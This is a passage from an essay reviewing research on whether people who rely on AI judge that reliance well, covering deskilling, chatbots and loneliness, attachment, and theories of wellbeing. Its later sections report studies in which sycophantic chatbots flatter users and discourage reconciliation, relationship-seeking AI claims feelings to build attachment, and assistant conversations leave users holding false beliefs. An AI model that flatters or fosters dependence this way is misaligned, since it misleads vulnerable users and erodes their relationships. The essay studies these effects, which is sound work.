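But a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues does not fit this explanation well. Throughout the study, its doctors also did some examinations with AI and some without it, and their unaided detection did not decline. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, doctors who already had high detection rates got better, even without AI, and the rest stayed about the same. The study covered a single centre, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI system. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers urge caution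 in interpreting the study. Together, these studies make a lasting loss of skill among colonoscopists look less likely than it did in 2025, but they don't rule it out.

### Did the doctors notice?

Budzyń and colleagues do not report whether the 19 doctors thought their detection had changed. The closest evidence is the researchers' reaction. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Romańczyk found the results surprising. Romańczyk and Budzyń said in an interview carried by The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most. Both work at one of the four centres, so a drop of this size was evidently not obvious to everyone there. But their surprise was about a result for 19 doctors, so it doesn't show that any doctor misjudged their own work.

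Any one doctor would have found the decline very hard to notice. On average, each did about 34 examinations without AI in the second period. At the old rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of these patients, and at the new rate in about eight. That is a difference of two patients over three months, and a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't know it was there. In the same article carried by The Hospitalist, Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist who was not involved in the study, says that his own rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in so few cases.

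Budzyń and Romańczyk sensibly advise doctors to track their detection rates with and without AI. But Bhuta's point applies here too, and a doctor would need hundreds of examinations before the figures meant much. The analyst can check her skill sooner, because she sees whether a script works as soon as she runs it. If she wrote scripts herself for an afternoon, she could learn more about her coding than a colonoscopist could learn about their adenoma detection in several months.

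### Longer periods and recovery

The analyst has relied on her assistant for a year, so the most useful evidence for her would come from a study at least that long that regularly asked people whether they endorsed their reliance and tested what they could do without it. There appears to be no such study. Rani and colleagues followed people for one month and asked what the AI had taught them, which is about perceived benefit rather than approval. Okumura's group followed doctors for three years, but the published discussion covers what the doctors detected, not whether they approved of using AI. A small loss after a month could level off or keep growing, so the shorter studies are a poor guide to her current skills.

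There is also little evidence on how quickly a lost skill comes back. The Norwegian doctors did as well after AI as before it, but they always had AI in between, so it is impossible to tell whether their unaided detection fell and recovered or never fell. Rani and colleagues infer some recovery within two weeks from a difference that may be due to chance. They also note that in research on other tools, some skills returned once people stopped using the tool, while others remained weaker.

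When the analyst says she could still write her own scripts, she may mean that she could do it this afternoon, or that she could do it after a few days of practice. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, and it would be enough for many purposes, though not during an outage on the day a report is due. To test both claims, her employer could have her work without the assistant for a week and give her similar exercises on the first and last days. The employer would also need to ask her beforehand how well she expected to do on each exercise, to find out whether she knew how much skill she had lost.

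## Do heavy chatbot users who feel helped become less lonely?

The man who takes his worries to a chatbot each evening instead of calling his brother says it makes him feel less alone. Nobody can check this the way the analyst's employer can check her coding, because no loneliness test has right answers. Researchers have to ask him how lonely he is, so they are comparing his claim that the chatbot helps with his own account of his loneliness.

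### What a loneliness scale can check

The UCLA Loneliness Scale, a common questionnaire, has 20 statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone", and people say how often they feel that way. Like most such scales, it doesn't mention chatbots, so the man's score is a partial check on his praise for the chatbot, though a weaker one than a coding test.

He may also think of the chatbot as a friend. He could then honestly say that he is still close to someone, even if he hasn't seen his brother since the spring. His score would make him seem less isolated from people than he is.

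The score could also get worse while his social life stays the same, because loneliness depends on the company people want as well as the company they have. If the chatbot raises his expectations of other people, as the flattering assistant in the three-week study may have done, he may truly feel lonelier.

For this reason, researchers also measure how much time people spend with others. In most of the studies below, this time is also self-reported rather than taken from records of calls and visits.

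### Relief after a conversation

There is good evidence for people's claims that a chatbot makes them feel less lonely right after they use it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner. People also expected less relief than they got. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* describes the relief found in such studies as about as great as that from talking to another person.

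Lu and Guo found that the companion chatbot Replika could ease the loneliness of students in China who used it, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn and her colleagues found that people feel connection and rapport immediately after talking to a chatbot, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

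An easier evening is worth something in itself. The man is also in a good position to judge it, because he only has to compare how he feels at ten o'clock with how he felt at nine, whereas the analyst had to imagine a week that never happened.

A chatbot can also help people talk to each other. In another of Dunn's experiments, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. If the man and his brother have quarrelled, the chatbot might help him most by working out with him how to begin the call.

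### Trials lasting several weeks

To find out whether relief makes people less lonely over time, researchers have to follow them for longer and compare them with people who did something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. Guingrich checked participants' screenshots to confirm they had done their daily task.

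The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score based on questions about belonging and satisfaction with relationships. Participants also rated whether the daily activity had harmed or helped their relationships with family and friends. The Replika group did not report significantly more benefit than the Wordle group, so on average, participants' ratings of the chatbot matched their scores.

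Within the Replika group, however, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike gave it more credit for improving their relationships. By the last day this correlation was 0.71, which is very high for psychology. Yet seeing the chatbot as humanlike was not significantly correlated with social health. People's sense of being helped seems to have depended more on how they thought of the chatbot than on how their social lives were going.

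That conclusion needs some caution because Guingrich and Graziano compared people's average social health over the three weeks, not how much it changed, and only 78 people in the Replika group finished. Those who saw the chatbot as humanlike also wanted company and support more than the others did when the study began. If their social lives were worse at the start, they could have improved a good deal and still had only ordinary scores.

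The participants had not sought out a companion, and few seem to have become attached to one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. People who seek out a chatbot because they are unhappy might respond very differently.

For the man, the obvious alternative to the chatbot is a person, and another trial compared the two. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Li, Dunn and others have since published it in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had used principles from research on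 relationships to make Sam consistently supportive.

Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Sam, the chatbot, did no better than writing in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted a person.

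This is good evidence that even a stranger can do something over two weeks that a well-designed chatbot does not. But these strangers were both first-semester students, in the same place with many of the same worries, and they might become friends. A man whose brother has gone to bed has no such person to text. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine for someone who is starving and has nothing else, as long as they don't replace better food. She says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely.

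Neither trial contradicts the findings of immediate relief, because a student could feel better after each chat with Sam and still answer questions about her life the same way at the end of the two weeks as she did at the start.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The largest of these trials came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or any topic the participant liked). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use with bad consequences.

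The reported results differ between versions of the paper. In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. In the October 2025 version, they report no significant effects of the conditions they assigned. Many descriptions of the trial still give the March results.

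The later result is safer to rely on. The earlier findings came from comparing people in different conditions who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the conditions affected how long people used it, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the expressive voice. Someone who types to a chatbot for ten minutes a day is more unusual than someone who talks to one for that long, so matching people on time partly undoes the random assignment.

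Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time participants spent with others. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial was using it. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. A participant who correctly reported being less lonely could therefore have been mistaken in crediting ChatGPT.

Both versions report that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, spent less time with others, and showed more dependence and problematic use, even after adjusting for their earlier scores. In a companion project at OpenAI, Phang and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users and used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in conversations. They also found more signs of dependence among very heavy users.

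These people chose how much to use the chatbot, so the result doesn't show that heavy use made them lonelier. Someone having a bad month may talk to the chatbot for longer and also end the month lonelier. In the randomized part of the trial, the expressive voice raised daily use by about 40% compared with text but did not significantly raise loneliness. This is a small reason to doubt that spending more time with the chatbot makes people lonelier. But the increase was less than two minutes a day, and voice differs from text in other ways, so this is far from a proper test of heavy use.

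### Lonely people seek out chatbots

Loneliness can look like an effect of chatbot use when it is really a cause, which researchers call *reverse causation*. This is a serious problem here because loneliness is one of the main reasons people start talking to companion chatbots. In a survey of students who used Replika, 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Even if Replika had helped every one of those students, they could still have been lonelier than other students.

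Surveys of people who already use companions avoid part of this problem, but their results are mixed. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, social network size and problematic use were more informative. Some types of user seemed to gain social confidence, while others risked becoming more isolated.

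*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Its wellbeing score combined six questions, including one about loneliness. People who used the chatbots more intensely reported higher wellbeing. But people who used them mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, especially if they used them intensely or were more willing to confide in them.

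The favourable half of this result partly reflects how the researchers measured intensity. Besides time spent, their scale covers whether people are proud to tell others that they use the chatbots and would be sorry to lose them, which is close to asking whether they approve of them. The result therefore partly means that people who approve of their chatbots also say their lives are going well, and a cheerful person might rate both highly. The link between intensity and wellbeing disappeared among the 237 users who also shared their chat logs, though that group was small and not typical.

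The unfavourable half could be reverse causation, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship, and they also had lower wellbeing, as such people generally do. The researchers found no sign that companionship from a chatbot made up for a small social network, which is some evidence that it doesn't work as a substitute.

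Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) makes a stronger claim, quoting Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran the survey, as saying that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. But the survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show that anyone became lonelier.

Many users wrote that the chatbots had given them emotional support or eased their loneliness, but users also described dependence, excessive use and withdrawal from other people. The survey prompted both kinds of answer by asking everyone about positive effects and then about negative ones. The answers are useful as descriptions, but they don't show which effect was larger for any one person.

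### Following people for a year

Repeated surveys can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months, asking every four months how often they had used chatbots socially. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that between 26% and 30% of people in any one survey had used chatbots socially.

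Suppose the man's chatbot use goes up between January and May. The researchers check whether he feels more isolated in September, after allowing for how isolated he already felt in May. They also check whether feeling more isolated in May predicts more chatbot use in September. If loneliness drove people to chatbots and chatbots had no effect on them, only the second pattern should appear.

When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt, feeling isolated predicted more chatbot use later, and chatbot use predicted feeling more isolated. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted feeling less connected.

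Dunn's explanation is that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would hardly change it, while feelings of isolation come and go. This is plausible, but the result for isolation could also be due to chance. The analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to a particular test in advance, and they urge caution. There is better support for the other direction, that feelings of isolation drive people to chatbots, because it appeared with both measures.

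Even a clear result would not prove that chatbots cause isolation, because something else could raise chatbot use first and isolation later. The researchers asked about major events such as moving house, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent, but such a list can't include everything that matters. If the man's brother takes a job abroad, the man may begin talking to the chatbot in the spring and feel the full loss only in the summer. A slowly developing depression could produce the same sequence. Fewer than half of the participants (979 of 2,149) completed all four surveys, so the results may also leave out some kinds of people.

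The Stanford group surveyed its Character.AI users again about a year after the first survey, and 439 of the 1,182 responded. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, mainly because people spend less time with others in person.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. How people reported using chatbots in the first survey did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. The use they reported in the second survey was associated with lower wellbeing, but they reported both on the same day, so either could have led to the other. The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they cannot say whether it had fallen.

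Spending less time with people also explains only part of the link. The estimated association between intensity of use and wellbeing is about −0.08 standard deviations. Time spent with others in person accounts for roughly −0.02 of that. The remaining −0.06 is larger but was not statistically significant.

The people who came back had started with lower wellbeing and less intense use than the people who dropped out, so contented heavy users were especially likely to be missing. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this as far as they could. Because of this difference, the drop in average life satisfaction between the surveys, from 4.99 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale, does not measure how much anyone's satisfaction fell.

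To learn whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of use, or assign something that changes how attached they become, as Kirk and colleagues did in a trial of relationship-seeking AI.

### Feeling helped and becoming lonelier

The most direct check would be to follow equally heavy users for months and see whether those who say the chatbot helps end up less lonely than those who say it doesn't. Researchers don't seem to have done this, so we can only work out what people who feel helped might be right about.

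Suppose the man rates his loneliness from 0 to 10 before and after each evening's conversation, and these are his averages for two months (the numbers are invented):

| | Before talking | After talking |
|---|---|---|
| **January** | 5 | 3 |
| **December** | 7 | 5 |

A conversation lowers his loneliness by two points in both January and December. But he starts the evening at 7 in December, up from 5 in January, so a conversation only brings him down to where he used to begin. If a researcher asked him in December whether the chatbot helped, he could truthfully say that it makes him feel less lonely, but a loneliness scale given the same day would show that he had become lonelier since January.

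The table doesn't show how the chatbot affected his loneliness over the year. Perhaps he stopped calling his brother because the chatbot was easier, and would have stayed at 5 without it. Or perhaps his brother moved abroad in March, and he would now be at 8 without the chatbot. In that case the chatbot has made him less lonely than he would have been, although he is lonelier than he was in January. He can roughly remember January, but he never experienced this year without the chatbot, so his opinion of its effect over the year deserves much less weight than his opinion of last night.

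Relief from loneliness could even be part of how a chatbot does harm. Loneliness can prompt people to call a friend, and if a chatbot relieves it every evening, they may never call. There is little evidence for this. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who used Replika reported a stronger wish for company and support than people who played word games. The difference appeared after one and two weeks, but not after three. People who want company don't always seek it, but this result gives little reason to think the chatbot had satisfied that wish.

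How much these findings should trouble the man depends on why he approves of the chatbot. If he approves because it helps him get through the evening, the studies of immediate relief support his view, and a higher loneliness score in December would not prove him wrong. If he approves because he believes he is gradually becoming less lonely, he has little evidence for that, since chatbots showed no clear benefit over word games or a journal in the trials lasting weeks. If he assumes he still talks to his brother as much as ever, he can check his phone's call log.

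## Does users' approval last?

If the man says in January that his evening chatbot is good for him, a researcher can check his answer by asking him again in June. By then he knows more, because he has seen what came of the advice he took, and the chatbot is no longer a novelty. If he has changed his mind, one of his answers was probably wrong, unless the chatbot or his needs changed in between.

If he still approves, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because whatever misled him in January may still be misleading him.

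Later judgements can also be mistaken. Suppose the chatbot helps the man write an honest letter to his brother, who replies angrily. The man may regret the letter because of the reply, even though it said what he wanted to say and might easily have gone well. Or by June he may have forgotten how bad the January evenings were and wonder why he ever needed a chatbot. His later judgement deserves more weight if he has learned something relevant since the first one, but not just because it came later.

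### Liking the AI less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish between *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and *wanting*, the desire to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may no longer enjoy slot machines and still play them every night. Neither is the same as endorsement. A user could enjoy conversations with an AI, look forward to the next one and still think the habit is bad for them.

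Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed both for four weeks. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday, and 1,820 reached the final session. The AI was Meta's Llama 3.1 with a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity that pushes its replies in a chosen direction. The researchers made five versions by changing the adjustment's strength and direction. The warmest encouraged a relationship with the user by joking, claiming to have feelings and talking about its own supposed experiences. The coldest was formal and did none of this. The researchers randomly assigned each person one version and one subject, either personal and emotional matters or UK policy.

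After each conversation, participants rated the AI on a scale from boring (0) to engaging (100). In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points, so a study that stopped after one day would have overestimated the lasting advantage nearly threefold.

Participants' growing boredom with the warm versions explains only about half of this. Their ratings of those versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while their ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over the month, each rating changed by between three and four points out of 100. Participants therefore enjoyed the warmth somewhat less over time, but they still rated the warm versions higher at the end. They rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

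Meanwhile, participants became more attached. Every Friday they rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI, and it rose in every group over the month, but faster with the warmer versions. At the end of the month, people who had used relationship-seeking AI were also 5.8 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future.

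One conversation does not seem enough to produce this last effect. In a parallel study, Kirk and colleagues gave 1,506 other people a single session and questioned them again a month later. The type of AI they had used made no significant difference to whether they expected to seek AI companionship. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are less reliable than comparisons within either one.

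Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people in good long-term relationships also become more attached as the excitement fades. They think this case is different, partly because participants felt less understood by the AI and less connected to it as the weeks passed. The month of use also had no discernible benefit for participants' emotional or social health. Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding AI did, but this advantage shrank over time. Its estimated effect on emotional health after four weeks was zero, with an interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way.

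That estimate compares warm AI with cold AI, so it cannot show whether talking to an AI is better than not talking to one. The single-session study provides a rough comparison. People who discussed emotional matters with the AI for a month ended with about the same emotional health as people who had used it once.

The results by subject are closer to the man's situation. At first, people who talked about emotional matters found the AI more likeable and engaging than people who talked about policy did, but this difference wore off. Their helpfulness ratings also fell by 0.28 points a session relative to the policy group's. Yet they increasingly said that they acted on the AI's advice or wished they could consult it between sessions. On a combined measure of the two, their lead over the policy group grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

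### What "one additional person in 23" means

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging the person found the AI, and wanting by the person's answer to the Friday question about sadness.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

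The researchers worry about the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less, because they see this pattern as a possible sign of dependency. But many more people came to both want and like the AI more. The table records only the direction of each change, so it groups a person whose liking fell by a fraction of a point with someone who had come to find the AI tedious.

The 23.0% includes people who used the coldest version. To find out how much relationship-seeking behaviour added, the researchers calculated the *number needed to harm*. Epidemiologists use this figure for how many people must be exposed to a risk for one more of them to be affected:

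number needed to harm = 1 / (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

The answer was also 23, by coincidence. This means that the pattern was more common with relationship-seeking AI by about 4.3 percentage points (1/23), not that one user in 23 becomes dependent. With the odds ratio of 1.28 that Kirk and colleagues report, this difference implies that about 25% of people showed the pattern with relationship-seeking AI and about 21% with relationship-avoiding AI, or roughly six and five people out of 23.

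The evidence for this difference is modest. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and got a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would have put the result on the borderline of significance. The result is stronger when people who had both a relationship-seeking AI and emotional conversations are compared with people who had neither. The number needed to harm in that comparison was 11, a difference of about nine percentage points.

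"Harm" is also a strong word here, because the study measured wanting with a single question about sadness. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. People are often sad when something ends, even if they don't want it to continue permanently.

To check what people reported, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose at the end between leaving at once and staying to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. The 44% who stayed had reported much more sadness than those who left, so the question about sadness seems to measure some real attachment. But people who had used relationship-seeking AI were not significantly more likely to stay than people who had used relationship-avoiding AI.

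### Ratings from people who acted on the advice

Participants in that trial were paid to talk to an AI they had not chosen, and they had little at stake in its replies. Users of Claude sometimes act on what it tells them, so their ratings can reflect what happened next. Sharma and colleagues found the above-average ratings for potentially disempowering conversations in a set of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025.

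The researchers then looked at conversations in which this potential seemed to have become real. The share of thumbs-ups was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude drafted and then regretting it, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

The ratings do not show whether users approved at first and then changed their minds, because the data do not follow anyone over time. The high and low ratings come from different conversations, mostly with different people, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Anthropic describes the low ratings as a reversal in its summary of the research, which makes it sound as if users changed their minds, and some probably did.

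The low ratings also partly reflect how the researchers found these cases. Regret was one of the main signs they used to identify people who had acted against their values, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The finding is good evidence that some users withdraw their approval when things go badly, but little evidence of how often they do. Ratings were also low when users seemed to have made value judgements that were not their own. This result deserves even less weight, because the researchers had found no clear examples of such judgements to test their detection method on.

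The high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs are more informative, because being misled can feel exactly like learning something. Some had come to believe that intelligence services were watching them, or that someone they admired was secretly in love with them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and some lost money or became isolated. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret, and one typical comment was "you've opened my eyes".

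Regret therefore misses harm that people do not notice. The man will regret following the chatbot's advice only if something goes wrong, he finds out, and he connects it with the advice. Suppose the chatbot convinces him that his brother has been manipulating him for years, and he stops calling his brother. If the claim is false, he has lost his brother for nothing, but he is unlikely to learn this now that they no longer talk. If asked in June, he would say that the chatbot had rescued him from a bad relationship.

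Harm that users don't regret may be more common than harm they do. In their main sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 48 of every 100,000 conversations, compared with 18 in which users had acted against their values. A researcher who counted only regretful users would therefore miss most of the false-belief cases.

These rates are rough. The researchers had only a handful of examples to check their method for finding such cases. Claude classified each conversation using only its text, so it could not check whether a user who felt deceived by a partner was right. The rated conversations are also not typical because, as Anthropic points out, people are more likely to rate a conversation that stands out as very good or very bad.

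### Why flattering advice is hard to regret

The advice itself can affect whether people discover a mistake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on this with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined being a person in a dispute from a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. Half of them talked to a sycophantic AI that took their side, and the other half talked to one that did not.

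The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic advice, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief that they were in the right** | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| **Willingness to repair the relationship** | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| **Rating of the advice's quality** | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
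| **Willingness to ask the same adviser again** | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to make peace. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Many described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair". They may have taken its agreement as confirmation from a neutral party, when the AI was mostly repeating their own view.

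It is less clear that the participants with real conflicts were wrong to approve of the advice. Outsiders had judged that the person in the imagined disputes behaved badly, but nobody heard the other side of the real ones, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues explain that they compared an endorsing AI with a critical one because people often took neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical AI making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice.

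The experiments ended soon after the advice, so they cannot show whether people still approved of it a month later. Many may well have, because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and someone who doesn't try to repair a relationship has fewer chances to hear that point of view directly. If the chatbot tells the man that his quarrel with his brother was entirely his brother's fault, he may keep approving of the advice partly because it discouraged him from making the call that could change his mind.

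Whether approval lasts matters to developers because they often train models on what people prefer in a single exchange. Kirk and colleagues point out that relationship-seeking AI is most appealing at that stage. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They gave it replies to 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into making users' judgements for them. Choosing the replies it scored highest made little difference to how often this behaviour occurred. On this test, at least, the model's scores did not favour such replies, although users seem to like them.

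### Some people may want to defer

Users may rate potentially disempowering conversations highly for a simpler reason that Sharma and colleagues mention, which is that they want to defer. Some people may be glad to have someone else decide what to say to a landlord or whether to go on a second date, and they might still want this even if they knew fully how it had turned out. In that case, a thumbs-up would be an early sign of lasting approval.

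This is plausible. Sharma and colleagues note that deference is not harmful in itself, and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. The users in their study were rarely pushed into anything. According to Anthropic, they asked for verdicts and ready-made messages, and usually accepted them with little resistance. The trial of relationship-seeking AI also somewhat supports this reading, since participants still found the warmer versions more engaging after 20 sessions, and for nearly half of them liking and wanting rose together.

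But people can keep wanting something they do not endorse. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which users said the AI was their only or main emotional outlet. About half of these users called this a problem and carried on. (An AI model wrote the descriptions, and the researchers warn that they were not always faithful to the conversations.) Both halves kept coming back, so how often they used the AI would not show which users saw a problem.

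People also usually want to defer only if the adviser is good. A patient who leaves a decision to her doctor would not be content with the wrong treatment just because the doctor chose it. The users who regretted sending Claude's messages had also wanted to defer, and may well want to again, but they did not approve of having done so that time. Even a user who feels more in control because of AI may be mistaken about what he has gained. Beacock (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, warns that people who feel an immediate boost in agency may not gain long-term capacity.

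If people approve because they want to defer, most of them should still approve once they know how the decision turned out. If they approve because the AI flattered them or was new to them, their approval should weaken. None of these studies followed the same users from handing over a decision to learning its result, so we can't tell which explanation covers more people, though each is probably true of some. The man's approval in June would be more convincing if something had happened since January that could have changed his mind, such as a long talk with his brother.

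## When reports and measures disagree, which should prevail?

Suppose the insurance company times its analysts' work and gives them a coding test without the assistant. The assistant saves four of the analysts one hour a week each, and on the test each of the four fails half the tasks she could do a year ago. All four had said relying on the assistant was good for them. If the measurements are sound, what should the researcher conclude?

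### Four analysts with the same results

The first analyst believed that the assistant saved her five hours a week and that she could still code. She was wrong about the facts, so her endorsement should carry little weight until she has seen the results and reconsidered it.

The second analyst already knew roughly what the test results would be, and she had accepted the loss of skill. She is sorry to lose it, but she wants the hour more, because she uses it to collect her son from school.

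The third analyst is moving into management and doesn't want to code again, so the test measured something she doesn't care about. The researcher should instead measure something she does care about, such as whether the reports she signs are correct. The results might still conflict with her approval of relying on AI.

The fourth analyst accepts the figures and says she doesn't mind. A year ago she would have minded a lot, because she enjoyed working out hard problems, which she now considers a waste of time. She can't use the results to correct her view, because she judges them by a standard the assistant helped form. Whether her approval should count depends on what makes something good for a person, which philosophers dispute.

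### If informed judgement is final

PhilPapers' *Well-Being* explains that, on subjective theories of wellbeing, something is good for you only if you have a favourable attitude towards it, or would have one under idealised conditions. Objective theories deny this. The standard in Claude's constitution, reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, is close to the subjective theories.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in his reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, so they are good for Lonnie even though he doesn't want them.

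The standard is what the idealised person would want for the actual one. An idealised version of the second analyst could write any script immediately, so she would not need an assistant herself. But she would know that the real analyst is slower and has a son to pick up, and might well want her to keep the assistant.

Railton's best argument is that people already question their own desires this way. Someone who wonders whether a thing she wants is good for her usually suspects that she knows too little or hasn't thought clearly. She would be reassured to learn that she would still want it if she knew everything, and more worried to learn that she wouldn't. She therefore has reason to accept this standard, but she may not have reason to accept a researcher's idea of a good working life.

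The main objection is that the idealised person may be too different from the real one to speak for her. Someone who knew everything might find the analyst's concerns as remote as an adult finds a toddler's. Railton also acknowledges that informed wishes are hard to measure, because giving people information can disturb their wishes in other ways. For example, an analyst who has just failed half a test might decide to stop using the assistant out of embarrassment.

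Railton partly answers doubts about whether full knowledge would lead to any definite set of wishes. We can often tell how one new fact would change what someone wants, and they might reach full knowledge through many such steps. This works only if the order of the steps makes no difference, which Railton calls a big "if". A researcher can take only the first few steps, such as showing an analyst her timings and her test score. If her verdict depends on which she sees first, there is little reason to treat either verdict as her informed judgement.

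The philosopher Wayne Sumner bases his account of wellbeing on satisfaction with life instead of desire. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) argues that wellbeing is about how well a life goes for the person living it, so it depends on whether that person can endorse her life by her own priorities. This focus on the person living the life is the best argument for his view, since it explains why her opinion should count for more than a stranger's.

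*What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) describes two conditions that Sumner adds in his later book. First, the person must know enough about the parts of her life that clearly matter to her that no further information would change her verdict. The third analyst could meet this condition without seeing her coding score. Second, the person's endorsement must be autonomous and not result from something like coercion or indoctrination. Sumner has in mind people in desperate poverty or under another person's control, who may be satisfied because they never had the chance to form their own values.

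The second condition doesn't clearly disqualify the fourth analyst because, as Petersen points out, Sumner doesn't fully explain what autonomy requires. A year of getting code quickly is far from indoctrination, and any job changes what people find tedious.

Petersen's main objection is about how judgements change over time. Suppose the fourth analyst sees her results in January and is appalled. By June her priorities have changed, and the same facts make her glad of the whole arrangement. Both judgements may be informed and autonomous, and Sumner's theory has no explicit rule for which has authority. If the latest judgement always prevails, whether last year was good for her could keep changing for as long as she lives.

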